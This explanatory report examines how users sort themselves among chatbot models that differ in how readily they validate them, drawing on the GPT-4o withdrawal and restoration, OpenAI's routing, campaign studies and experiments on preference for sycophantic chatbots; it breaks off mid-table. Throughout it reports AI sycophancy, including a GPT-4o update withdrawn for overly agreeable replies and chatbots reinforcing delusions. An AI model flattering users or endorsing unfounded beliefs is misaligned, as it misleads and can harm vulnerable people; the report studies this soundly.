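# Selection effects when users can pick among AI models with different values

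## What do users choose when they choose a model?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes its replies with a language model, a program that a company has trained on huge amounts of text and then adjusted so that people find its answers useful. Large services run several models, and many let users pick which one answers them. The models differ in speed and ability, and they can also differ in how they treat the user. If a user shares a shaky business plan, one model may tend to praise it while another tends to point out the gap in the budget.

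People who are free to choose among models will sort themselves. Those who enjoy praise may choose a model that praises them, and they may differ from other users in age, health, mood or number of friends. This is a safety question because a chatbot can hurt some people more easily than others. If the people most at risk also choose the flattering model most often, harm could be concentrated in a small group and barely change the averages across all users. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what exactly users are choosing.

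### The forms of choice at the end of 2026

ChatGPT, which a billion people use each week according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), offers most of the kinds of choice that users now have. The most visible is a menu of versions, which is mostly a paid feature. In mid-November 2026, paying subscribers got GPT-6 by default but could pick the older GPT-5.6 Sol instead, according to OpenAI's guide to the menu, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. A slider sets how long the model works on an answer. People on the free plan or the cheaper Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna and cannot switch versions; they have only a button that gives Luna more time. In business accounts, an administrator may shorten the list of versions.

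That menu was out of date within days. On 23 November OpenAI began adding a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to ordinary chat for subscribers and announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol on 23 December. *ChatGPT dostaje nowy model. Dwa starsze idą w odstawkę* (Banasiak, 2026), a Polish news report, gives OpenAI's reason as freeing computing capacity for newer models and adds that the company plans to routinely withdraw models two generations old. *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol becomes the default. *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans called the replacement inferior and the change "painful".

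In early December, a subscriber can still stay on the older version, but only for a few more weeks. Such windows are usually short. OpenAI set 14 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-5.5, as Jin reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026). In May, the company kept GPT-4.5 available for another 30 days and o3 for another 90, both for paying users who looked for them in the settings, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew and then restored, partly because some subscribers told the company that they preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026).

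A user can also keep the same model and change its manner. ChatGPT has a standard style and six other "personalities": Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Each can be set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI's help page for these controls, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, describes them as a way to keep the same capabilities and "adjust the vibe".

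Finally, a person can leave for another company's chatbot, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. OpenAI can then see that the person has stopped sending messages, but not what happens to them afterwards.

Choosing a model only partly determines the behaviour a user gets. In August 2026 OpenAI changed how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves in ordinary chat but not in its coding and office products, so the behaviour behind that name differed between products. A subscriber who uses up an allowance may get answers from a different model until the allowance resets. OpenAI also wrote in October 2025 that when a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would sometimes switch it to a different model from the one the user had selected. Where a service does this, the people who most need a careful answer may get one whichever model they picked, if the software recognises their distress.

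### Values and skill

It is easy to think of models as better or worse, like students with different marks. Two models of equal ability can still give different replies, because training has left them with different priorities. Three priorities matter most here: the user's approval of the reply, its accuracy, and the user's longer-term interest. In a simplified picture, a model gives each possible reply a score

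$S = w_a A + w_t T + w_l L$

where $A$, $T$ and $L$ are the reply's marks for approval, accuracy and longer-term interest, and the three $w$'s are the weights on them. The model then gives the reply with the highest score. Take the business plan again, with invented marks out of ten. The approval-heavy model has weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Reply | Approval | Accuracy | Longer-term interest | Score, approval-heavy model | Score, other model |
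|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 9 | 3 | 2 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Points out the hole in the budget | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |

Both models register the hole by giving the praise a low mark for accuracy, but they weight that mark differently. Real models contain no such table, and the weights are shorthand for tendencies that come from training. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate highly what pleases them at the time, which can increase the weight on approval. Making a model more capable without changing the weights doesn't fix this, and may only make its praise more persuasive.

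A chatbot that gives accurate answers can also be bad for a user in the long run. A lonely person could spend an evening talking to a chatbot that says nothing false and still end up worse off if the conversation replaces a call to a friend. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language that could increase isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

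In real products, skill and values change together. OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, changed both. In OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, which is mostly a gain in skill. The company also wrote that the updated model offers "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", which is a change in priorities. A subscriber who switched models could not get one change without the other.

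OpenAI's menu describes its models by speed, cost and the difficulty of the work, and doesn't label how readily each one agrees with users. Many users of any given model will have chosen it for its coding or speed, which should weaken any sorting by how much users want validation. Others will have learned from experience which model suits them. Loyalty to an old version is also poor evidence that users want flattery. In November, people protested the retirement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had adjusted three months earlier to correct users more.

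### Tone and agreement

The warmth control raises a separate question because people often confuse warmth with agreement. Suppose a user writes: "My manager ignored my idea today. She obviously wants me out, so I'm resigning tonight before she can fire me." A model could agree without warmth: "Your reading is correct. Resigning first puts you in control." It could also disagree warmly: "I'm sorry, what a miserable day. But one ignored idea doesn't show she wants you out, and I'd sleep on it before sending anything."

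The chilly reply agrees with the user, endorsing a claim about the manager for which the user has given almost no evidence and supporting a step that is hard to undo. The kind reply takes the user's feelings seriously but disputes the conclusion. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should similarly acknowledge the feelings of a user who seems to be in distress or to hold ungrounded beliefs, without reinforcing inaccurate or harmful ideas.

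Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when that is not warranted. OpenAI used the word in this sense in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update over what its *Model Release Notes* call "overly agreeable responses". The chilly reply above is sycophantic, unlike the kind one. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, even if the wording is gushing. Users sometimes notice sycophancy. *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'* (Caddy, 2026) describes people who love the constant praise that others find annoying.

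A validating model tends to affirm the user's views, feelings and plans. Some of that affirmation will be deserved, and some will be sycophancy. A restrained model supports the user but withholds agreement when it judges that agreement isn't warranted. That judgment can be wrong. For example, a restrained model may cast doubt on a user's sound suspicion about a manager. The two labels are relative, so the same model can be validating compared with one rival and restrained compared with another.

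OpenAI says on its help page that choosing a personality for ChatGPT does not alter what it can do or the safety rules it follows. The page gives sample answers from seven personalities to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an hour's silence after a message. The tone varies (Efficient is curt, Cynical is teasing, Friendly is gentle), but all seven give the same answer, that an hour's silence means very little. This shows that tone can change while substance stays the same, but the case is easy because the user already suspects the right answer, and OpenAI picked the examples. A user who is certain of something false would be a harder test.

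OpenAI's descriptions of the styles also allow for differences in substance. The company recommends Candid when "sugarcoating would get in the way" and promises that it will point out risks and gaps. It says Friendly reflects the user's thoughts back, though it should also bring up trade-offs. Somebody who picks Friendly over Candid may therefore hear less criticism of a plan, even with the same model and the same safety rules. OpenAI doesn't promise that every style will agree with users equally often, and only measurement can show whether a user who asks for more warmth also gets more agreement.

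### Vulnerable users and the figures that describe them

A vulnerable user is a person whose condition or circumstances raise the risk of harm from a chatbot. Common examples are psychosis, suicidal thoughts, isolation and youth. Vulnerability can be a lasting trait, such as a chronic psychotic illness, or a passing state, such as the sleepless week after a bereavement. If it is mostly a trait, the same people will remain at risk on the same model, but if it is mostly a state, a person who usually chooses sensibly may choose differently during a bad week. ChatGPT's warmth setting carries over into new chats until the user changes it, so a choice made during a bad week or in good health can outlast that state. Researchers may measure vulnerability by a diagnosis, a questionnaire score or signs of distress in the text of a chat, so two studies of "vulnerable users" may be about different kinds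 of people.

Companies learn about their users' welfare mainly from prevalence figures and A/B tests. A prevalence figure is the share of all users, or of all conversations, that show a given sign of harm or distress in a period. Even a small share can be many people. If a service has a billion weekly users, one in ten thousand is 100,000 people. In an A/B test, a service randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. The two groups should be alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so the versions probably caused any difference that appears later.

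When users choose freely, there is no guarantee that different models will have similar users. A model's choosers are the people who pick it when they are free to, and its user mix is the proportions of different kinds of people among its users. If two models have different user mixes, their users can fare differently even if both models affect people in the same way. A selection effect is a difference in how users fare that comes from who chose each model rather than from what the models did.

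Hospitals are a familiar example of a selection effect. If a town of 10,000 people has 100 in hospital, and 5 of them die in a month along with 10 of the 9,900 people outside, the monthly death rate is 5% in the hospital and about 0.1% elsewhere. The hospital's rate is higher because its patients were already sicker when they arrived. If 12 of them would have died at home, the hospital saved 7 lives, even though the raw comparison makes it look harmful.

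The patients' poor health on arrival is an example of selection on risk, in which choosers are already more likely to come to harm whichever option they take. The town also illustrates selection on effect, in which an option changes its choosers more or less than it would change other people. Treatment helps someone with pneumonia far more than it helps a healthy person. The effect on choosers (here, 7 lives saved among 100 patients) can therefore be far from the average effect of moving everyone in town from home to a hospital bed.

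If a chatbot service finds more distress among users of its validating model than among users of its restrained one, the comparison alone doesn't show why. The validating model may be making its users more distressed, or it may be attracting people who were already distressed, and could even be comforting them.

There are therefore three separate questions. The first is whether vulnerable people choose the validating model more often, which they might do without coming to harm. The second is whether the model harms those who choose it. It could do so even if vulnerable people were no more drawn to it than anyone else, though the harm would then be less concentrated. The third is whether any harm would be visible in the service's own figures.

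## What happened when users could go back to an older model?

From August 2025 to February 2026, people who paid for ChatGPT could switch from its newest model back to GPT-4o, an older one that many of them found warmer. OpenAI described the newer model, GPT-5, as less sycophantic, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. GPT-4o was therefore the more validating of the two, though they also differed in reasoning ability and writing style. Nobody set this up as an experiment. OpenAI published one percentage about the people who switched back, and most of the other information comes from those users' own posts.

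### Removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Most people who used GPT-4o during that time had never changed the default. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default and withdrew GPT-4o along with several other models.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the older models, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to spare users a confusing menu, and GPT-5 came with software that picked a suitable model for each question.

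Complaints soon filled r/ChatGPT, a forum on Reddit. Some users had lost a tool their work depended on. Others described a personal loss, and one user wrote in a post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By 12 August GPT-4o was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Users on the free plan did not get it back.

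Altman seemed surprised, writing that attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger than the kinds of attachment people have had" to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. By late October his tone had changed. Questions about GPT-4o swamped a live question-and-answer session, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Altman told the audience that some users really loved the model and that it was also "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but he didn't say whether these were the same people.

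Users of another AI product had reacted this way before. In 2023 Replika, an app that offers AI companions, removed its erotic role-play features. Many users experienced the change as the death of their companion and felt betrayed by the company, according to earlier research reviewed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Replika's users had come for companionship, so strong attachment among them is easy to understand. People use ChatGPT for many other purposes, including spreadsheets and homework. Only a minority of its users were attached to it, and nobody outside OpenAI knew how large that minority was.

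### Routing away from the chosen model

Within weeks of the restoration, selecting GPT-4o no longer guaranteed an answer from it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. Reasoning models take longer to answer, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently.

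Users noticed the switching later that month and protested again. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system chose a model for each message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more conversations than acute distress does. In October, OpenAI changed the system for users who had selected a model that doesn't do extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o. The sensitive parts of their conversations now went to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

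OpenAI had some evidence that the switch would help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who worked with the company judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. The clinicians rated replies but did not follow what happened to users afterwards.

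Routing makes it harder to measure GPT-4o's effects on users during this period. Suppose a subscriber selected GPT-4o in November 2025, used it for recipes and jokes, and told it one night that life felt pointless. If the software flagged the message as sensitive, a different model wrote the reply. That subscriber counts as someone who chose the validating model, but got a reply from the restrained one when the difference mattered most. Comparing people who chose GPT-4o with other users after September would therefore understate GPT-4o's effects, good or bad, when it answers every message.

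Routing may also have changed who stayed. *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) questioned people found mainly through the campaign to keep the model. Of 129 former GPT-4o users who had left ChatGPT, 103 gave routing as their main reason. Among 421 who still used GPT-4o, 92% reported that ChatGPT had switched models when they shared personal experiences or feelings, and 71% reported it during creative writing. These people had reason to be annoyed and to remember every switch, so the percentages are little evidence of how often routing happened to an ordinary user. The survey does suggest that some of the people who talked to GPT-4o about their feelings had left by the winter.

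### Retirement

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It argued that its newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that nearly everyone had moved to GPT-5.2. It said only 0.1% of users picked GPT-4o on a given day. To Vima, paraphrasing people briefed on the decision, reports that officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

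OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that Altman had promised more warning. OpenAI went ahead on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April, but only inside custom versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model.

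*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were setting up their own chatbots through the API. The Star's *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026), a republished BBC report, describes a woman in Michigan who regarded her GPT-4o companion as her husband. She tried a newer version of ChatGPT, found it rude, and moved the companion's memories to a separate platform she had built. So when a company withdraws a model, some of the users who chose it leave the service instead of moving to the default, and the service's safety figures no longer include them.

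The campaign was still running in October 2026, when *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, recounted its history. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with several hundred paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model, or, if it would not do that yet, to at least promise not to delete them. A new proposal for publishing the weights appeared on 7 October, shortly before OpenAI was due to switch off the oldest API version.

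The main petition had more than 20,000 signatures in February and 23,930 by 11 October, so it gained few after the model was gone. A petition for open weights had only 472. The campaign's only success has been the restoration of August 2025.

### What the 0.1% counts

OpenAI put the share at one user in a thousand but didn't turn it into a number of people, and journalists' estimates differed widely. Quiroz-Gutierrez arrived at about 100,000 by assuming 100 million daily users. The Star also gives 100,000, but describes the 100 million as weekly users. That is far too low, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to both Willison and Platformer. TechRadar's *I'm losing one of the most important people in my life* (2026) starts from 800 million weekly users and gets 800,000. To Vima gives only "hundreds of thousands".

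The estimates differ because OpenAI did not say what the 0.1% is a share of. If it is a share of weekly ChatGPT users, 800,000 is about right. If it is a share of daily users, the answer depends on a daily total that OpenAI left out of the announcement.

Even a reliable daily number would not be the number of people who used the model. Someone who opens GPT-4o on Tuesdays and Saturdays is missing from the count on the other five days. If $N$ people choose the model on an average day, and each of them does so on $d$ days a week, then the number who choose it at some point in the week is

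$P = \frac{7N}{d}$

To illustrate with invented numbers, if 300,000 people choose GPT-4o on an average day and each of them uses it three days a week, the whole group is 700,000 people. The less often each person uses it, the more the daily figure understates the size of the group, and someone who turns to GPT-4o only on bad nights would rarely be counted.

The 0.1% is also a share of all users, including the many who could not select GPT-4o because they did not pay at least $20 a month. If one user in twenty paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. The actual percentage depends on how many people subscribed at that price or higher. How many users on the free plan would have picked GPT-4o is unknown, but they may well have included people with little money and few alternatives for support.

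Choosing GPT-4o also took effort, because subscribers had to find it in a sub-menu for every new chat, while GPT-5.2 was the default. The February petition for open weights emphasized this, arguing that months of automatic switching to GPT-5 had lowered the 0.1% figure. The objection is fair, although it comes from an interested party. People with a mild preference for GPT-4o probably gradually switched to the default, leaving those who cared enough to select GPT-4o each time. The 0.1% is better evidence of how many people strongly wanted the model in January 2026 than of how many would have liked it in August, and OpenAI's announcement contains no August figure for comparison.

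The group was still small. By every press estimate, more than 99% of ChatGPT's users were using other models on a typical day in January, and OpenAI was right that most usage had moved on. But we can't tell from that figure who the remaining users were or how they were doing.

### Who stayed

Researchers outside the company have mostly studied posts. For *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 74 posts in Japanese and 76 in English from 8 and 9 August 2025, the first days of the protest. Nearly all came from the social network X. He counted a post as showing attachment if it described the model as something like a person, such as a trusted partner or an only friend, and left out technical complaints and passing jokes. He found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to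 others. It could also reflect differences in who posts on X in each language, and he acknowledges that selection effects are likely.

Lai read a larger set of 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model and 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. More than half fitted none of the study's categories. The posts came from just 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could shift the percentages a lot.

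Complaints on Reddit give a similar impression. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of the 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on r/ChatGPT in the week after its release, or 30.5%, involved therapy, companionship or some other emotional use. Such uses made up only 1.8% of ChatGPT use overall. Either the people who used ChatGPT this way lost more when GPT-4o was removed, or they were more likely to write about it, and we can't tell which from the number of complaints.

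The largest study is Wu's, which covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style or quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could fall into two categories. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and had only begun to check the results against human judgement, so small differences between categories mean little. Even so, the study shows that many campaigners objected to how OpenAI had treated them as customers, which is a separate complaint from wanting to be flattered.

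Posts like these come from the most vocal users. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study wrote about ten posts each over eight months. Even if all of them belonged to daily GPT-4o users, they would be about 6% of those users by the lowest press estimate and less than 1% by the highest. These studies don't include people who kept using GPT-4o quietly or who were too unwell to campaign. Anyone could post under the hashtag, including people who had moved to another model months before.

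Duchesne and Xu come closest to asking about health, in a survey they ran in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of 549 respondents who used or had used GPT-4o, 359 (65%) reported a disability, an illness or a mental health condition. Respondents also rated their lives on a ten-point scale, before GPT-4o and while they had stable access to it. Among those still using the model, people with a condition recalled an improvement of 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for people without one.

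These answers suggest, but can't establish, that vulnerable people were drawn to GPT-4o and benefited from it more than others did. That would be selection on effect in the opposite direction from the usual worry. The organisers had advertised the survey partly as a study of accessibility, which would attract people with disabilities, and respondents rated their earlier lives from memory at a time when many feared losing the model. Duchesne and Xu openly state that they belong to the campaign and rely on GPT-4o themselves, and they warn against applying the results to average ChatGPT users.

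The reporting on individuals has similar limits. Of 41 people who told the BBC's reporter that they were mourning GPT-4o, 12 said it had helped them with learning disabilities, autism or ADHD in ways that other chatbots had not. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has collected about 300 cases of delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default for more than a year, so many of those users may never have chosen it, and it would appear in a large share of cases even if it were no more harmful than any other model.

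No published study appears to have compared the mental health of people who chose GPT-4o with that of other ChatGPT users. Wu deliberately avoided drawing conclusions about anyone's psychological state, and neither Naito nor Lai measured it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Three months later, 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day. These figures don't show how much the two groups overlapped, because OpenAI did not break its estimate down by model.

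## Who prefers a validating model?

Campaigns attract the people who care most, so the campaign for GPT-4o is weak evidence of what other users prefer. To find out, researchers have given people chatbots that differ mainly in how readily they agree. In most of these experiments, participants generally preferred some validation to none. A validating model will end up with a more vulnerable set of users only if vulnerable people prefer validation more strongly than others do, and there is much less evidence about that.

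### A blind choice among three chatbots

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each participant then discussed it briefly with three chatbots, labelled only A, B and C. The sycophantic chatbot supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

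The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 273 people (54.6%), compared with the third expected if people had picked at random. The test statistic in the paper implies that neither of the other two chatbots was chosen by more than 125 people, less than half as many. Neither the order of the conversations nor the topic made a detectable difference.

People who chose the validating chatbot were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best. They also found it easier to talk to than people who preferred the challenging chatbot found theirs. But they were no more likely to say that their chatbot gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice.

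These reasons match the results of another of the team's experiments, in which 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic one clearly higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked a different group what they would look for, people said they valued emotional support and recognition far more from someone close to them than from an AI system. Surveying people about what they want from AI would therefore have been a poor way to predict which chatbot they picked.

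In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, those assigned to the sycophantic chatbot kept feeling more understood than those assigned to the other chatbots, and the feeling grew slightly over time, so the appeal doesn't seem to be just novelty.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 54.6%. Each conversation lasted only three turns, and participants didn't have to keep using the chatbot they chose. The neutral chatbot was also unusual, because a second step removed any remaining validating or affirming language from its draft replies. Nobody could choose a chatbot that was openly affectionate but also willing to disagree, as in the kind reply to the employee who wanted to resign over one ignored idea. Some of the 273 might have preferred that. Even with these limited options, 45% of people chose something other than the sycophantic chatbot.

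### Ratings from people who had no choice

Other researchers have assigned each person to one chatbot and compared the ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. The 2025 version of the paper gives detailed ratings for two experiments with 1,604 people.

In one study, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either defended or condemned what they had done.

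In both experiments, people who got the agreeable version rated its quality 9% higher on average and trusted it 6 to 9% more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher on average, which in the live conversations was a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. This doesn't mean that 13% more people would use it again.

The comparison was also more extreme than a choice between two real products. Cheng and colleagues instructed the unsycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Someone told this about their own behaviour may rate the chatbot poorly even if they don't particularly want praise.

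Warmth may partly substitute for agreement. In the Reddit experiment, some replies had a casual, intimate tone and others sounded more like a machine. Agreement did less to increase people's intention to return when the tone was friendly. The result was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a model that agrees with users less often could keep more of them by being kind.

People may also choose a validating model without realising it. Participants praised their chatbot as objective or unbiased about equally often whether it had defended or condemned them. Someone who chooses a model because it seems fair could therefore end up with one that mostly agrees with them.

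Both teams compared sycophantic chatbots with an unusual alternative, either a chatbot stripped of its validating language or one that condemned the user. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also included an ordinary chatbot among their four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. This baseline had no special instructions about its manner. An objective version put accuracy above agreement but was instructed to stay respectful. A soft-sycophantic version was supportive and criticised only gently, while a hard-sycophantic one agreed even at the expense of the facts.

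Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through standard tests. In one, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. In another, the chatbot read two opposing accounts of the same conflict, and the researchers counted how often it told both parties they were right. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the versions, and rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

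| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Took both sides of a conflict | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | | |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73, against 4.26 for the baseline. But ratings did not differ significantly between the baseline and either sycophantic version, although the hard-sycophantic one gave up true claims far more easily. The economists Conlon and Schwardmann even found that people slightly disliked extra sycophancy.

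The baseline chatbot was already quite agreeable. In one of Naveed and Fain's tests, its answer matched the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, whereas a chatbot that ignored the user's opinion would match it about half the time. People may dislike a chatbot that validates them less than they are used to, but not care if one validates them more. That would explain why sycophantic chatbots did so well against the stripped-down and condemning ones but no better than an ordinary one.

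The ratings may also overstate how much people's preferences would affect their behavior. Participants exchanged about as many messages with the objective version (3.6 per discussion) as with the hard-sycophantic one (3.3), though this is weak evidence because the study required a certain number of exchanges. Policy debates are less personal than a quarrel with a friend. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or how it expressed that disagreement.

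### When a shared taste sorts people

If vulnerable people like validation as much as everyone else does, both groups will choose the validating model at the same rate, and its users will be the same mix as those of the whole service. Most of them will be typical people who like being understood.

How far the user mix can shift depends on the model's popularity. Let $p$ be the share of all users who choose the validating model, and $p_V$ the share of vulnerable users who do. Vulnerable people then make up a larger part of the model's users than of the whole service by a factor of

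$R = \frac{p_V}{p}$

Because $p_V$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $1/p$. If 54.6% of people choose the validating model, as in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, $R$ is at most 1.83. So if one user in ten is vulnerable, vulnerable people can make up at most 18% of the model's users, even if all of them choose it.

When a model has few users, all of them could in principle be vulnerable people. In January 2026, for example, only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users picked GPT-4o on a given day. A model far more validating than the default could also have few users. If the average person gains nothing from the extra sycophancy, such a model may attract only a minority with an unusual taste for it, and average ratings don't show who those people are.

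In their main article, Ibrahim and colleagues don't break down the 273 people who chose the sycophantic chatbot by loneliness, mental health or any other measure of vulnerability. Their planned analyses of the choice covered participants' rankings, their reasons and the order of the conversations. In some of their other experiments, the team tested whether sycophancy had stronger effects on people with fewer social ties or more agreeable personalities, and found that it didn't. But those participants couldn't choose a chatbot, so the tests can't show who would have picked the sycophantic one. The team has put its data online, so others could analyze who chose the sycophantic chatbot if the survey recorded suitable traits.

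Cheng and colleagues also examined whether responses varied with age, gender, personality, attitudes towards AI and how often participants used it. Some of these traits were related to the ratings, but none significantly changed how much people favoured the agreeable version. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy. This counts against the idea that only a few fragile people enjoy it. However, they didn't report measures of loneliness, depression or psychosis, so the people of most concern could still differ from the rest.

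### Adolescents and the chatbot that says it cares

The most direct evidence that vulnerable people have a stronger preference for a validating model comes from adolescents. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online. The children were 11 to 15 years old, and 94% had already used a chatbot.

Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot used what the researchers call a relational style. It spoke as "I", said it cared, told the student their ideas mattered and promised always to be there. In the other, it used a transparent style. It was kind, but mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and talked about what students in general experience. In both, the chatbot encouraged the student to raise the problem with the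 group.

The adolescents then chose which chatbot they would talk to in real life, and the parents chose one for their child. Some said both seemed equally good.

| | Relational | Transparent | Both equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents | 66.8% | 13.8% | 19.4% |
| Parents | 53.4% | 28.8% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or weren't sure. Among the adolescents, 27 wanted neither, compared with about 35 who chose the transparent one. If we count everyone, the share who preferred the relational style drops to about 60%.

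The difference between the generations may partly come from the wording. Parents' answer options described one chatbot as a friendly "best-friend" and the other as an honest "helper", while the adolescents' options had no such descriptions. The word "honest" could easily have led parents to choose the helper on principle, but more than half still preferred the best friend.

Adolescents rated the relational chatbot as more human, likable and trustworthy. The largest effect was on emotional closeness, which averaged 3.6 out of 5 for the relational chatbot and 2.8 for the other. Some adolescents may well have thought that the relational chatbot also gave better help, since its average score for helpfulness was 4.29, against 3.88. Kim and colleagues say that the adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful, because this difference wasn't statistically significant, but that conclusion is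 shaky. The gap was wider than the one for trust, which was significant after the researchers adjusted for traits such as age.

To compare the adolescents who made different choices, the researchers used questionnaires from PROMIS, a set of health measures developed with the US National Institutes of Health. Most of the results are T-scores, which show where a person stands relative to a reference population:

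$T = 50 + 10\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$

Here $x$ is the person's level of, say, anxiety, $\mu$ is the average level in the reference population and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people in that population differ. An average person scores 50. A score of 60 is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people if the scores follow a bell curve. A high score is desirable for relationships but not for anxiety or stress.

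| Measure | Who answered | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | Parent | 46.6 | 51.9 | 5.3 |
| Anxiety | Adolescent | 51.3 | 44.9 | 6.4 |
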